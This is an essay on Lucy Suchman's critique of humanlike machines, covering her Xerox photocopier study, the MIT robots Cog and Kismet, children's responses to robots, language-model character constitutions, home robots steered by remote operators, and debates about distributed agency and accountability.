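# Lucy Suchman's "Human-Machine Reconfigurations" and the critique of humanlike machines

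## The photocopier study and the 2007 edition

*Human-Machine Reconfigurations* is a book by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman about the relations between people and computers and the claim that some machines can act, converse or think as people do. It is the 2007 second edition of *Plans and Situated Actions* (Cambridge University Press, 1987), a study of people struggling with a photocopier. The first edition criticized the artificial intelligence (AI) of its day and was read mostly in human–computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. The second edition reprints that text and adds chapters on humanlike robots, software agents and the nature of agency, which Suchman defines at its simplest as the capacity for action.

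Suchman studied at the University of California, Berkeley, and came to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1979 as a doctoral student interested in the anthropology of American institutions. In a 1986 talk, later published in *Talk with Machines, Redux* (2021), she counted roughly 200 computer scientists and two anthropologists at the center. According to Malone's profile of her career, *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, Suchman finished her doctorate in 1984, co-founded PARC's Work Practice and Technology group, and left in 1999 for Lancaster University in England.

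### The copier and its help system

The study began after customer service managers from Xerox came to PARC to report that buyers of a large new copier found it "too complicated". The company's advertisement had shown a figure in a white lab coat and promised that users need only press the green start button. Suchman spent about 20 hours in offices watching new users. She saw that they were confused but was too confused herself to say why, so she decided that she needed video. She persuaded her colleagues to install one of the copiers at PARC and filmed co-workers trying to use it. They were scientists and engineers, and they had trouble too. Suchman concluded that people struggled because the machine was unfamiliar, not because they lacked technical skill, and that better instructions could reduce the work of making sense of a new device but never remove it.

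Her colleagues, meanwhile, were building an "intelligent, interactive" help system to coach people through using the copier. They based it on the planning model then current in AI research, in which a plan is a stored specification that generates action, and understanding another person means recognizing that person's plan. In *On rereading*, Duguid (2013) connects the project to the larger ambition of building computers that can do whatever people do. If people are computers in Alan Turing's formal sense, this is possible in principle, and a machine that cannot communicate intelligently may merely lack computing power. Before turning to Suchman's book, Duguid also raises the possibility that the idea itself is at fault.

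Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), her dissertation as issued by Xerox, explains how the help system worked. Users first answered on-screen questions about their originals and the copies they wanted. The program derived a job specification from the answers, then turned the specification into a plan, which it displayed as a series of instructions. The last instruction on each display called for an action that the copier's sensors could detect, such as closing a cover. When the sensors detected the action, the next display appeared.

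The program chose what to show by working backwards from the final step of the procedure. It first checked whether the conditions for that step were met. If one was not, it went back to the earlier step that would meet it and displayed the instructions from there.

This worked well in one case that Suchman transcribes. Two users had copied from a bound document, found the page too large for standard paper, and started the job again with the reduction feature on. The cover was still closed, so the program skipped the instructions for opening it and placing the document, and went straight to the Start button. Later the same pair made the loose-leaf master copy that two-sided copying required, then restarted once more. Their job description still mentioned a bound document, so the program displayed instructions to open the device for bound documents, a step they had already finished. It had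 no record of what the users had done before, only the present state of the sensors and the answers they had given.

### An episode in four columns

For the main study, Suchman filmed first-time users of the help system doing tasks that she had seen novices struggle with in offices. She encouraged them to work in pairs but did not require it. Two people sharing a simple job have to tell each other what they think is going on, so the researcher can hear it too.

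She then arranged the transcripts in four columns. The outer two hold what the users said and did that the sensors could not detect, and the designers' reasons for each of the machine's responses. The inner two hold the user actions that the sensors registered and the effects that the users could see. Any understanding shared by user and machine had to be based on what was in those inner columns.

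In the episode below, condensed from Suchman's transcript, two people want four copies of a loose document of three pages.

| Users' actions the machine could not detect | Users' actions it could detect | Effects available to the users | Design rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| | | Display 7: place all originals in the document handler | Loading the originals |
| | Put a single page in the handler | Display 8: press Start | Ready to print |
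| One looks around for the button; the other points to it on the screen | Select Start | Four copies come out; Display 9 | Job complete; originals should come out |
| "So it made four of the first?" Looks at the display. "Okay." | | Display 9 remains | |
| | Remove the first page | Display 10 | Copies should come out |
| Holds the second page over the handler: "Does it say to put it in yet?" | Put the second page in | Display 9 again | Originals should come out |
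| Reads the instruction to remove the original; says that she has moved it and put in the second | | Display 9 remains | |

The two versions of events differ from the first action. The instruction on Display 7 was to load all the pages, but earlier copiers had taken one sheet at a time, and nothing on the tape suggests that the pair consulted the instruction. The sensors registered paper in the handler, which was all the program required, so a new display appeared. The users took it as confirmation that they had done the right thing, as people do in conversation when the other person carries on.

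The users then took pressing Start to mean "four copies of page one", while the program made four copies of whatever lay in the handler. Nothing in the output could distinguish the two. The question "So it made four of the first?" would have alerted any bystander who knew the copier. In a conversation, it would have been an opening for repair, in which people notice and correct misunderstandings. The user looked to the screen for an answer and found "The copies have been made", which fitted her understanding of what had happened.

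The difference began to matter only with the second page. The user loaded it as the obvious next step, but the program detected paper in a handler that should have been empty, so it repeated the instruction to remove the original. She read this as a description of what she had just done. Each side was now, in effect, waiting for the other, and the job stopped.

Suchman calls this kind of trouble a garden path: the mistake goes unnoticed when it happens, and its source is hard to trace by the time the trouble appears. She also describes the reverse, a false alarm. Two users who wanted five copies of a bound document found only one in the tray and concluded that something had failed. The copier was working as designed, since it had to make a single master first. Because its sensors had detected no fault, the program displayed nothing to reassure them.

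Suchman grants in a footnote that a simple test, checking for more than one page, would have caught the loading error. But she argues that such a test stands in for something an observer picks up just by listening, and that other versions of the problem will be harder to test for. She seems right about the kind of difficulty involved, but her reply leaves open how far a patient designer could get by adding tests.

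Suchman describes the photocopier study as uncontrolled experimentation. It covers first encounters with one prototype, on jobs chosen because they caused trouble. It gives no error rates and does not follow users as they gain practice. The transcripts do show how the failures happened. People build mutual intelligibility, their understanding of one another, moment by moment from talk, glances and shared surroundings, and almost none of this reached the program. Suchman calls this unequal access to a shared situation "asymmetry".

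### Plans as resources for action

In the planning model, a plan is in the actor's head and directs behavior. Suchman treats plans as things that people make in thought, in talk or on paper, then refer to as they act and cite afterwards to explain what happened. She borrows an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which a man goes round a supermarket with a list from his wife. The list specifies what to buy, but not which aisle to try first or how to choose between two brands, and he manages without being told. Instructions are incomplete in the same way. The copier's display could refer to "all" the originals, but the user had to connect that word with three particular sheets.

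Situated action is Suchman's term for action as people work it out in particular circumstances. Many readers thought she was arguing that people do not really plan. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) defended the older cognitive science that Herbert Simon had helped to found. They wrote that the situated-action school as a whole claimed planning is irrelevant to everyday activity.

Such readers had some excuse, because the original text opens with a contrast that can suggest that some people plan, others improvise, and Suchman prefers the improvisers. The contrast, taken from the anthropologists Thomas Gladwin and Gerald Berreman, is between a European navigator who charts a course and relates every move to it, and a navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, who keeps an objective in view and steers by wind, waves and stars. But Suchman goes on to write that action is in essence Trukese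 "however planned or unplanned". The European navigator also has to deal with the actual sea. In a 1999 interview that Malone quotes, Suchman said, "Definitely people make plans".

A milder but longer-lasting misreading is that plans are usually enough and situated action takes over when they fail. In her 2021 afterword to the conference talk, Suchman lists this among the common mistranslations of her argument. She answers that carrying out a plan takes abilities the plan does not specify, even when everything goes to plan. Her best evidence is a stretch of transcript in which nothing much goes wrong. A user reads out an instruction to lift a latch up and to the left, and her partner tugs at it without success. Then the partner looks at the picture, exclaims "Oh, the whole thing", and raises the entire assembly. The sensors registered a correct step because the users had worked out what the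 instruction meant.

Suchman also makes a stronger claim, that no plan can *ever* fully specify these abilities and that this remains an unsolved problem for computational machines. One prototype cannot prove that. The claim relies on ethnomethodology, the study of the everyday methods by which people make their activities orderly and intelligible, and in particular on Harold Garfinkel's argument that instructions can never be made complete. Someone must always fit them to the case at hand, and any instructions for doing so would need fitting too. This is a good argument against treating plans as complete recipes, but it applies less obviously to a machine that does not work from a stored plan.

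### What the new edition changed

The 2007 edition keeps the 1987 text as chapters 2 to 10, with very minor editorial changes. In new footnotes, Suchman updates the references and comments on wording she had come to regret. In chapter 1 she tells the story of the copier project and responds to the book's readers. In chapter 11 she returns to plans and widens the subject to scripts and the many other devices people use to order their work. Chapter 12 covers software agents, wearable computers and "smart" environments, and chapter 13 covers the conceptions of the human in AI and robotics. In the last two chapters she asks how people might stage and design their encounters with machines differently.

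Suchman gives two reasons for leaving the old text unchanged. The book had been an intervention in AI and HCI at a particular moment, and its significance was tied to that moment. She also believed that its argument held "equally well" two decades later, a claim about machines that evidence from later machines can weaken.

Suchman's own position had meanwhile moved towards science and technology studies (STS), the social and historical study of how people make and use science and technology. STS researchers study laboratories, offices and workshops up close, and by 2007 many of them spoke of "nonhuman agency", meaning that devices as well as people play a part in what happens. Suchman wrote the new chapters mainly for STS researchers.

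In the 1987 book, Suchman asked what people bring to an exchange that a machine lacks. In the 2007 chapters, rather than simply joining in extending agency to devices, she asks when the categories of human and machine become relevant, how people and devices produce sameness or difference between them on a given occasion, and with what consequences. She adopts the question "which differences matter, here?" from the feminist theorist Sara Ahmed. She also draws on Donna Haraway's term figuration, the way language and artifacts convey a picture of what the human is, and Karen Barad's idea of the cut, the drawing of a boundary that makes one arrangement appear as a separate user and machine.

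The copier transcripts already contain a small example of how a machine comes to seem humanlike. A user reading about the "Bound Document Aid" began to ask where it was, and at that moment the display changed to a picture of it. The designer had foreseen the question, and Suchman counts the match as a success of the design. But the display changed because the copier had finished setting its control panel, not because the user had asked. Since people habitually hear whatever follows a question as its answer, the coincidence made a prepared picture look like an attentive reply. In 1985 Suchman noted the irony and went on to cases in which the designer had guessed the wrong question. Under the later inquiry, the impression of a reply itself needs explaining.

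Xerox marketed the copier as self-explanatory, and such claims suggest to buyers that workers will need no time to learn new equipment. Suchman's analysis implies that firms must invest in helping their workers learn an unfamiliar machine, however well designed it is, and she remarks that promotional material seldom mentions this.

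## What Cog and Kismet assumed about being human

In chapters 13 and 14 of the 2007 edition, Suchman turns to engineers who, unlike the copier's designers, wanted their machines to resemble people. She asks what these engineers thought a person was.

### Reading a machine for its makers' assumptions

Her method is to look for figuration in Haraway's sense. Suchman explains in *Figuring Service in Discourses of ICT* that Haraway starts from the idea that all language, even technical and mathematical language, consists of tropes, turns of phrase that carry associations from one area of life into another. An engineer who calls a computer's storage "memory" borrows a word from human life and also suggests that human remembering is a kind of storage. Devices can carry such associations too. In *Feminist Research at the Digital/Material Boundary*, the text of a 2013 talk, Suchman (2016) adopts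 Haraway's idea of technology as "materialized figuration", an arrangement that links persons and things in a meaningful way. To *re*configure people and machines is to picture them differently and so to join them differently. "Reconfigure" is also a pun on the systems engineer's everyday term for rearranging connections.

Nobody can copy everything about a person, so anyone who builds a humanlike machine has to decide which features make it humanlike. No finished science of the human settles that choice, and builders rely on ideas already common in their culture, such as the mind as a reasoner lodged in a body. Those ideas come from particular people in particular places, yet the builders present the result as a model of the human in general. An observer can therefore study the machine to find out what its makers assumed, and can learn as much from a failed robot as from a successful one.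 In chapter 13, *Figuring the Human in AI and Robotics*, Suchman calls the imitation a "powerful disclosing agent" for assumptions about the human, and she finds the assumptions behind these leading-edge projects remarkably familiar.

Suchman's evidence that a particular picture of the human passes as universal comes largely from Alison Adam, a historian of science who had worked in computing. Suchman presents this evidence in a 2008 handbook chapter that later appeared in German as *Feministische Science & Technology Studies (STS) und die Wissenschaften vom Künstlichen* (2019). In 1972 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published *Human Problem Solving*, which offered a general psychology of information processing. They treated the identity of their experimental subjects as irrelevant. Adam concluded from clues in the book that the subjects were apparently all men and mostly students at Carnegie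 Mellon University. Their tasks were formal logic, chess and cryptograms. Cognitive scientists nonetheless took the results to show that all intelligent behavior is a goal-directed search through possible moves. In the late 1980s Newell started a large program, Soar, to apply the theory.

Students at one university might solve problems as everyone else does, so Adam does not show that the theory is false. Her point is that those who say they do must prove it. The choice of tasks is arguably the greater weakness. A chess problem has a definite goal and a fixed set of legal moves, so anyone who solves it is bound to look as if they are searching through moves. Looking after a sick child has neither, and Adam argues that AI's account of the knower leaves out this kind of bodily and practical care, which has historically fallen to women.

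Her other main case is Cyc, a project of the 1980s and 1990s in which Douglas Lenat and colleagues tried to write down the common-sense knowledge that other programs lacked. They modeled what everybody knows on dictionaries and encyclopedias, and added new kinds of object as the need arose. They had ten years and money from American industry, but the project's end date slipped well past that.

### A body for the mind

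Soar and Cyc had no bodies. Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had argued since the 1980s that leaving out the body was the mistake, because nobody can model knowledge separately from perception and movement. In 1993 his group began to build Cog, a humanoid robot. "We don't want our robots to be aliens," Brooks told MIT News (1994). He said he would know the team had succeeded when the graduate students felt bad about switching the robot off. Four years later he told MIT News that building a thinking robot "forces us to ask the right questions" about intelligence, because all the parts have to be there for it to work.

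Cog was a torso with a head and two arms. Adams, Breazeal and colleagues write in *Humanoid Robots* that it had 22 independent directions of movement, which they chose to match human movement as closely as they could. Each eye had two cameras, one for fine detail and one for a wide view. Springs between the motors and the joints let the arms give way when they met an obstacle or a person.

Kismet, created by Brooks's doctoral student Cynthia Breazeal, was only a head on a platform. *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, by Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues, describes its folded-paper ears, red rubber tubing lips and doll's eyes with false eyelashes. Breazeal modeled the robot's behavior on that of an infant who cannot yet speak. Kismet responded to sights and sounds, including the tone of a speaker's voice, with babble and facial expressions.

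The laboratory's attention system shows how engineers implemented a social impulse. Separate detectors scored the camera image for motion, strong color and faces, and the program added up the scores to decide where the robot should look. When the robot's motivation system was set to seek social contact, the program gave the face scores more weight, so the robot tended to look at people, though a bright moving toy could still score higher. The program also lowered the scores for anything the robot had been looking at for a while, so its gaze moved on.

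Breazeal, Brooks and their colleagues hoped that a robot able to read and return ordinary social cues could learn from anyone. People would need no special training to teach it, and it could also learn by imitating them.

Suchman grants that this was a departure from disembodied AI but thinks it left the older assumptions in place. In the handbook chapter she argues that the roboticists valued the body for what it contributed to a working mind, and still treated reasoning towards goals as primary. They then added emotion and sociability as further components that a rational agent needs. They also assumed that the world exists ready-made, apart from the body that perceives it. In practice, they had to arrange a world of stimuli that the robot could handle. Adam is more sympathetic to Brooks, but she too finds that his robots are individuals with bodies in physical surroundings, but without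 a place in society.

The laboratory's own account of emotion supports Suchman's critique. Adams and colleagues call an emotional model a critical component of a socially intelligent robot. In their example, an instructor demonstrates a task too quickly, the robot displays a confused expression, and the instructor slows down. Confusion is treated here as a way to control the speed of teaching, and nothing in the example requires the lesson to matter to the robot.

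Suchman's charge that Cog assumes a primary mind fits the robot's arms less well. When Cog turned a crank, a pair of simulated neurons at each joint inhibited each other, which produced a rhythm. The program had no model of the arm or the crank, and the movement came from the interaction between the rhythm and the physical arm. The same control settings also let Cog saw wood, swing a pendulum and play with a Slinky.

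### Meeting the robots

Most people knew these robots from pictures. Photographers showed Cog from the waist up, so that it seemed to stand free. But Emily Corbato's photograph *Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Lab (CSAIL)* (2003), from the Computer History Museum, shows the robot in its room with two racks of processors, display panels and cables. Kismet's web page offered videos of its exchanges with Breazeal and a few other selected people, with narration that told viewers what to see. Suchman places the videos somewhere between documentary and product demonstration. A recording plays the same way every time, and she argues that viewers come away thinking the robot's abilities are just as dependable and, like a living creature's, still developing.

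We can check this against Turkle and colleagues' record of how the robots behaved over many sessions in the summer of 2001. Laboratory members were working on both machines throughout. At various times Kismet had trouble following eye movements, responding to sound or producing speech, and one of Cog's arms did not work at all. The videos did not show these failures, but the laboratory was not hiding them, since Breazeal and Brian Scassellati, the chief developers of Kismet and Cog, co-wrote the account that reports them.

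Brooks had defined success by a human reaction, reluctance to switch off the robot. Sherry Turkle, a clinical psychologist and ethnographer, studied such reactions in 60 children. Each child spent about 20 minutes with a robot, talked to a researcher about it, and then came back for a half-hour group session. Most children met only one of the two robots.

The children worked hard to keep the relationship going. When Kismet was silent or babbled, they decided that it was deaf, ill, shy, asleep or speaking a foreign language. An eight-year-old who showed it a toy dinosaur and heard something like "Derksherk" concluded that Kismet had named the toy. Most children thought the robots were "sort of alive", less because of what the machines could do than because they felt that the robot knew and liked them. They also nearly always gave the robots a sex, usually seeing Cog as a man and Kismet as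 a little girl. Boys tended to prefer Cog, and Kismet appealed more to girls. Children bring such associations with them, but the builders chose to give Kismet eyelashes, and a robot meant to model humans in general ended up resembling a particular kind of person.

Scassellati thought it wrong to let children leave believing that Cog was alive. So after playing with it, 30 of them saw the computers that ran it and the monitors that displayed its camera images, and then controlled it themselves. This made almost no difference to whether they thought Cog was alive. Nine-year-old Blair had called it alive because it moved on its own. After controlling it from a computer, she said that it felt more alive, "maybe because this time I got to move it".

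The study was exploratory. It observed children from volunteer families meeting the robots for the first time, and it had no comparison group. Turkle and colleagues give the children's ages as 8 to 13 but describe several who were 5, 6 or 7, which matters for a finding about what children believe to be alive. Researchers sometimes prompted a hesitant child with questions that already presented the robot as a partner, such as "Can you try to get Cog to wave at you?"

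Even so, the result is awkward for any critic who expects the illusion to end once people see the machinery. In chapter 14, *Demystifications and Reenchantments of the Humanlike Machine*, Suchman offers an alternative that does not depend on this expectation. She treats capacities for action as produced by arrangements of people and things, rather than simply held inside an individual. On this view, Scassellati opened up the wrong thing, because the children saw only inside the robot, while the arrangement also included the adults in the room.

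Alač, Movellan and Tanaka (2011) study those adults in *When a robot is social*. They draw on more than two years with a team developing RUBI, a robot for toddlers at a university preschool, and analyze two episodes closely. In one, RUBI's batteries were too weak to run its computers. The lead roboticist and a teacher turned away from it and began to rehearse a game in which children hand toys to the robot. Greg, aged two, took hold of a toy pizza and kept looking at RUBI. The roboticist followed his gaze, reached over and waved RUBI's hand. Greg put the pizza in it, and the roboticist said "Thank you!" in a high voice. The toddlers kept giving RUBI toys for the rest of the session, although it was switched off.

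The other episode had the opposite outcome. The team put two small robots of a different type on the floor. A hidden operator could make one move and giggle, while the other stayed still for comparison. To remove his own influence, the lead roboticist sat beside the robots and pretended to read. The toddlers came in excited, pointed at the robots and tried to get him to look, but he would not. They then began to avoid looking at the robots too, apart from quick glances when one moved, and eventually left the area.

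Alač and colleagues conclude that the robot "is in fact social", but that its social character does not lie only in its body or its program. They accept that design matters, and Greg knew what to do with RUBI because he had met it when it worked. Their evidence is two episodes picked from a long study, so it does not show how often either pattern occurs. The second session was also not neutral, because ignoring a child who is pointing at something sends a strong message, as the roboticist himself recognized. The session does show that movement and giggles were not enough to hold the toddlers' interest when an adult was indifferent. Turkle and colleagues attribute much of the response of the children they studied to the robots' eye contact and gestures, but attentive adults were present at every session, so they could not separate the robots' effect from the adults'.

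Suchman's own reading of a later robot, Mertz, concerns people who had no such minders. Researchers set up Mertz for a week in the lobby of MIT's computer science building, chiefly to test how well it could recognize faces and pick up words. One group of visitors filmed their meeting with it and posted the video on YouTube. "Subject Objects" (Suchman, 2011) uses the video as one of three examples of how people stage encounters with robots. Suchman later explained that she loved it because, unlike most demonstrations, it was impromptu. The video shows behavior that doesn't appear in the researchers' graphs. The visitors sometimes turn themselves into cartoonish speakers to suit what the robot can process, and sometimes turn to each other, laughing and puzzled, so that Mertz becomes an object again.

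Turkle's children held on to the relationship through repeated breakdowns, whereas these visitors moved in and out of it within a short video. One clip, chosen because it was appealing, cannot overturn a study of 60 children. But the clip makes it harder to say simply that people *believe* a humanlike robot is a social being. The visitors treated it as one when the exchange required it, and stopped when they had something to say to each other.

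### Robots as tests of theories

Brooks's group could reply that they built the robots to test scientific theories, and that Suchman misreads them as a self-portrait. Adams and colleagues list testing models from developmental psychology and cognitive science as one of their three guiding principles, and they report results. They taught Cog to reach in the same order as infants learn to, first looking at an object and then stretching out an arm. The robot watched its own hand, used the distance from the target to correct itself, and reached effectively after a few hours of practice. For the arm movements, the team used a theory, based on research on frogs and rats, that the spinal cord blends a small set of basic postures. Implementing it in Cog showed that the theory explained how to blend postures within a given space but not how to reach outside it.

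This finding limits the disclosure argument. If the machine had only reflected its makers' assumptions, they could not have learned from it where one was incomplete. A theory derived from frogs is also hard to describe as a culturally particular picture of the human.

The tests were also limited, since Cog's success with the crank shows that its mechanism is sufficient to produce rhythmic movement, but people's arms may work differently. The builders assumed more as the project moved from arms to social life. They wanted to model how a child comes to recognize that others have beliefs and desires, and had so far built systems that found faces and eyes. Starting with those systems assumes that understanding other people begins with one individual inspecting another. Suchman, who comes from ethnomethodology, would start with the exchange between them, and improving the face detector would not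 have tested one starting point against the other.

### Assistants trained on human writing

Large language models, the programs behind today's chat assistants, have since replaced Cog as the usual example of a humanlike machine, and they raise a different objection. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing. No engineer gives it a theory of emotion or a list of social cues. Suchman's argument begins with builders who have to decide what is human, but the builders of language models seem to let the training data determine this.

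That is true only of the first stage of training. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its assistant, Claude, which it uses in later training to shape the assistant's character. The traits it hopes for include curiosity, calm, warmth, directness, openness and courage. A company could instead have chosen reserve over warmth, or deference over directness. The constitution also says that words such as "good" and "wise" carry their normal meanings. Adam would presumably ask whose normal meanings those are, as she asked whose common sense was in Cyc. Anthropic is aware of the difficulty, since the same document asks Claude to act in ways that people with very different values could accept, but the company still had to choose a character for Claude.

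Claude differs from Cog in that its builders have written down how they picture it, so a critic has less to infer. Their constitution also departs from some inherited pictures, describing Claude as a new kind of entity, distinct from the robots of science fiction and from a digital human. The builders still use the vocabulary of human virtue, partly because they expect that a model trained on human writing will tend to reason in human concepts anyway.

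The objection is partly right. A constitution records what a company wants, but the finished model also has habits it picked up from millions of writers, which nobody at the company chose individually. Someone who read all of Claude's behavior as evidence of Anthropic's assumptions would often be wrong. But the company decides which of those habits to train away, and Anthropic accepts in its constitution that leaving a trait to the training data is also a choice for which it is responsible.

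## Autonomous machines and the people and things they depend on

While the builders of Cog and Kismet tried to reproduce a human body and human feelings, other engineers cared more about making machines independent. By 2000 they were designing software agents, programs that would sort a user's email, filter information or schedule meetings without waiting for a command. Suchman discusses these programs in chapter 12. *Figuring Service in Discourses of ICT* had already compared them to Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's comic stories, who brings the tea exactly as his employer likes it while remaining barely visible.

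### The tireless servant

The comparison was plausible, since one company had named its search service Ask Jeeves. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and his coauthors gave a more detailed example in *Scientific American* in 2001. In their scenario, a woman named Lucy learns at the doctor's office that her mother needs physical therapy. Lucy's software agent looks up the prescribed treatment, finds well-rated clinics within 20 miles that the mother's insurance covers, and searches for appointments that suit Lucy and her brother. It proposes a plan, and they ask for changes. Suchman remarks that somebody still has to drive the mother to the appointments.

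Designers wanted such an agent to be autonomous and also to do just what its user wanted. Suchman points out that employers know this difficulty, because the more freely an assistant can act, the less certain they can be that it will act in their interest. She traces the appeal of machine autonomy to an assumption that agency is located inside individuals, so that a machine becomes an agent by acting apart from people. She also thought "autonomous" a surprising word for a program that sorts email. That complaint is now dated, because AI agents work through long technical tasks with nobody directing each step.

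Suchman's *Agencies in Technology Design* draws on a 1995 essay by Alexandra Chasin about women, servants and machines. Chasin argues that people who picture machines as servants divide the world into "us", who have a lot to do, and those who make things easier for us. This groups human servants with machines, which blurs the difference between a maid and a dishwasher and reinforces the one between the maid and her employer. Selling a machine as labor-saving also draws attention away from the people whose labor it depends on, such as programmers, bank staff and the workers in poorer countries who make the chips.

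Chasin adds that in the United States of the Reagan and Bush years, households acquired more electronic appliances while the number of domestic workers also rose. She concludes that electronics reinforce the idea that "a service class of being(s) is proper and even necessary". The trend counts against forecasts that smart machines would replace domestic workers, at least in that period, but it is weaker support for her conclusion. Growing inequality could have let rich households buy more appliances and hire more cleaners, without the appliances making anyone more comfortable with having servants.

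### A home robot and its operator

NEO, a humanoid robot for housework from the Norwegian-American company 1X, is a good test of Chasin's argument. In April 2026 the design magazine Dezeen introduced it as a servant, in Bah's *Dezeen In Depth features an America's first mail-order servant robot* (2026). In July, Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) gave the price as $20,000, or $499 a month, and reported that the robot was due in American homes at the end of the year. At first it would not be fully autonomous, and operators would steer it. By late October 1X was selling NEO, and Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described it as working under the control of a person in a virtual-reality headset. Autonomy is a bigger obstacle than the hardware. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026)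 describes tendon-driven hands with a sense of touch, but adds that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

So a customer who buys a robot also gets a remote worker, at least for a while. This fits Chasin's account almost literally, and it fits Suchman's remark that the promise of machine servants is to relieve us of the moral dilemmas and inconveniences of delegating work to people. A family that hires a cleaner has to meet the cleaner, agree on pay and decide whom to trust with a key. A family that buys a robot need never see its operator, although the operator has to see the room to work in it, and Mielnik reports doubts about customers' privacy.

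On the other hand, the operators are not a secret, since magazines in Poland and Russia tell their readers about them. If NEO hides labor, it does so in a weaker sense, because people can find out about the operators but do not see them in the picture. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), which covers ten videos by robot makers, offers some evidence for this. In three videos, all by Figure, the company stated that the robot was acting autonomously. One was partly labeled, five gave no indication, and the tenth, 1X's own, had no captions to check. None of the makers stated when a person was steering. 1X also did not make clear whether a person was steering in the text of its launch post on X, which had 69 million impressions. Ten videos are a small sample, but most people will form their idea of a home robot from these videos.

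NEO's dependence on operators may also shrink. If it learns to load a dishwasher unaided, Chasin could still point to the people who build, repair and train it. Suchman cites Ruth Schwartz Cowan's work showing that household appliances depend on human labor and create new kinds of it. But far less labor per household may remain, and critics who only check whether hidden workers exist would miss that change. They have to find out how much work is left, and who does it, for each machine.

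### Where the capacity to act lies

People ordinarily think of agency as a property of an individual, one that a person has and a hammer lacks. The question about NEO is then whether it has any agency yet. Engineers who try to build autonomous agents share this view with many of the critics who think the engineers will fail.

Researchers in actor-network theory, a school within STS, aim for what they call generalized symmetry. They describe the contributions of people and things in the same terms, and treat a person's capacity to act as an effect of relations with things. One of Suchman's examples is Dawn Goodwin's study of anesthesia. As a patient goes under, the work of keeping the patient alive passes gradually to the staff, their machines and their routines, and later it passes back. Although the anesthetized patient can do very little, the patient still communicates a great deal through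 bodily signs, sometimes ambiguous, that the anesthetist has to interpret. A description that gave each participant a fixed amount of agency would leave out most of what the anesthetist manages.

Barad, who trained as a physicist, makes a more radical claim. An actor-network study can begin with people and devices and trace how they connect. Barad holds that the relation comes first, and that separate people and devices result from a cut within it. The idea comes from a reading of the physicist Niels Bohr, who treated a measured object and the means of measuring it as a single phenomenon. The physicist uses a particular apparatus to draw a temporary line between the object and whatever observed it, and with a different apparatus the line would fall elsewhere. Suchman applies this to computing, using "the interface" as a name for many such cuts between users and machines.

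Barad means this as an account of reality in general. A reader could accept Bohr's account of measurement and still doubt that an office worker and a copier have no separate existence before they meet. Suchman's studies depend only on the weaker claim that people draw the line between human and machine differently depending on what they are doing, and that it matters where they draw it.

### Whose work, and which differences

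According to Suchman, feminist researchers add to the idea of arrangements by looking for the work that holds an arrangement together, especially work that earlier accounts ignored, and by asking who gains and who loses from how people draw its boundaries.

Margun Aanestad studied keyhole surgery, in which a camera and video monitors replace the surgeon's direct view into the body. Each change to the equipment forces further changes, and nurses, most of them women, do much of the work of fitting everything together. Their part in the operation becomes more central, but they remain marginal in the usual picture of an operating theater. Aanestad calls their work design, although few people would recognize them as designers.

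Suchman is wary of the obvious remedy of declaring that nurses are innovators too. Doing so would give them credit but keep the assumption that only innovators deserve credit. She also wants to question why innovation is valued so highly.

Her other case is Janet Freed, the assistant who transcribed the Macy Conferences on Cybernetics, ten meetings between 1946 and 1953. In a photograph of the last one, Freed sits with her back to the camera and reaches towards a machine. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles imagines how such work looks to a man who dictates a letter and leaves to catch a plane. When he returns, the letter is on his desk, and as far as he can tell, his words got there by themselves.

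In a strictly symmetrical account, Freed and her machine both helped to turn speech into print. This is accurate but leaves out that she was an employee serving the people at the table, and that she, unlike the machine, could mind being forgotten. Suchman therefore accepts that humans and machines shape each other but denies that this makes them equivalent. With Barad, she asks for an account of both their relations and their asymmetries. She had already seen one asymmetry in the copier study, where only the users could look around the room for a clue.

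### The engineer at the workstation

Suchman's example of an arrangement is a civil engineer using computer-aided design (CAD) software. Suchman argues that, for an experienced engineer, the drawing on the screen is a connection to the real road rather than an abstract replacement for it. The lines refer to particular roadways, natural features and buildings, and to the people and politics of the project, much of which the program cannot represent. The engineer can read them because she has spent long periods at the site, talked with others on the project and worked through its many other documents. The screen also becomes a place to work, with its own constraints and possibilities.

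Susanne Bødker, whom Suchman cites, noticed that the role of software shifts as people use it. When a program is unfamiliar or something goes wrong, people work on the program itself. At other times they work through it on something else. In Barad's terms, the cut moves. During a software fault, it falls between an engineer and her CAD system, and once she has fixed the fault, it falls between the engineer with her CAD system and the road she is designing.

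The program has no face, feelings or social skills, and it would hardly count as humanlike by the standards of Cog and Kismet. Suchman still calls the interface, when in use, "a powerful site of expanded, sociomaterial agency".

Suchman attributes the capacity to the arrangement as a whole. Defenders of the ordinary view would call this tool use, in which the engineer acts and the software helps. She could not do the job without the software, but she could not do it without oxygen either, and that does not make the air an agent. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the software is an agent, but Suchman does not claim that. Her claim also matters in practice, because someone who has never seen the site may use the same software to produce drawings that look just as good, yet miss what is wrong with them. A firm that credits the skill to the software may cancel the site visits, and one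 that credits it to the engineer alone may not understand why she does worse after a change of system.

### Who answers for what happens

An account that spreads agency over many people and things seems to excuse each of them from responsibility. Suppose the road floods because the drawings specified too small a drain. If an arrangement of engineer, software, surveys and meetings had the capacity to design the road, then the arrangement presumably made the mistake as well, and it is hard to hold an arrangement legally liable. The engineer's employer and the software company might both find this convenient.

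Barad replies that people draw the boundaries between humans and machines, that these boundaries have real consequences, and so "accountability is mandatory". In the case of the road, people are accountable for deciding which calculations to leave to the software, whether checking them counted as part of the job, and how much time to allow for it. Suchman adds that this kind of accountability requires people to understand an arrangement's good and bad effects and to stay involved with it, whether or not they can identify a single author.

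The reply refutes the excuse that "the system did it", because people put the system together and decided what to leave out. It is less useful for dividing the blame. A court has to decide how much each party owes, and a better understanding of the arrangement will not settle the amount. That also requires a more ordinary principle, such as that people owe more the more they knew and the more they could have changed. Suchman's position does not rule out such a principle, because who must answer for an action is a separate question from how many things it takes to produce it. This distinction also matters for autonomous weapons, to which Suchman later applied the same argument.

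### A test that reached real people

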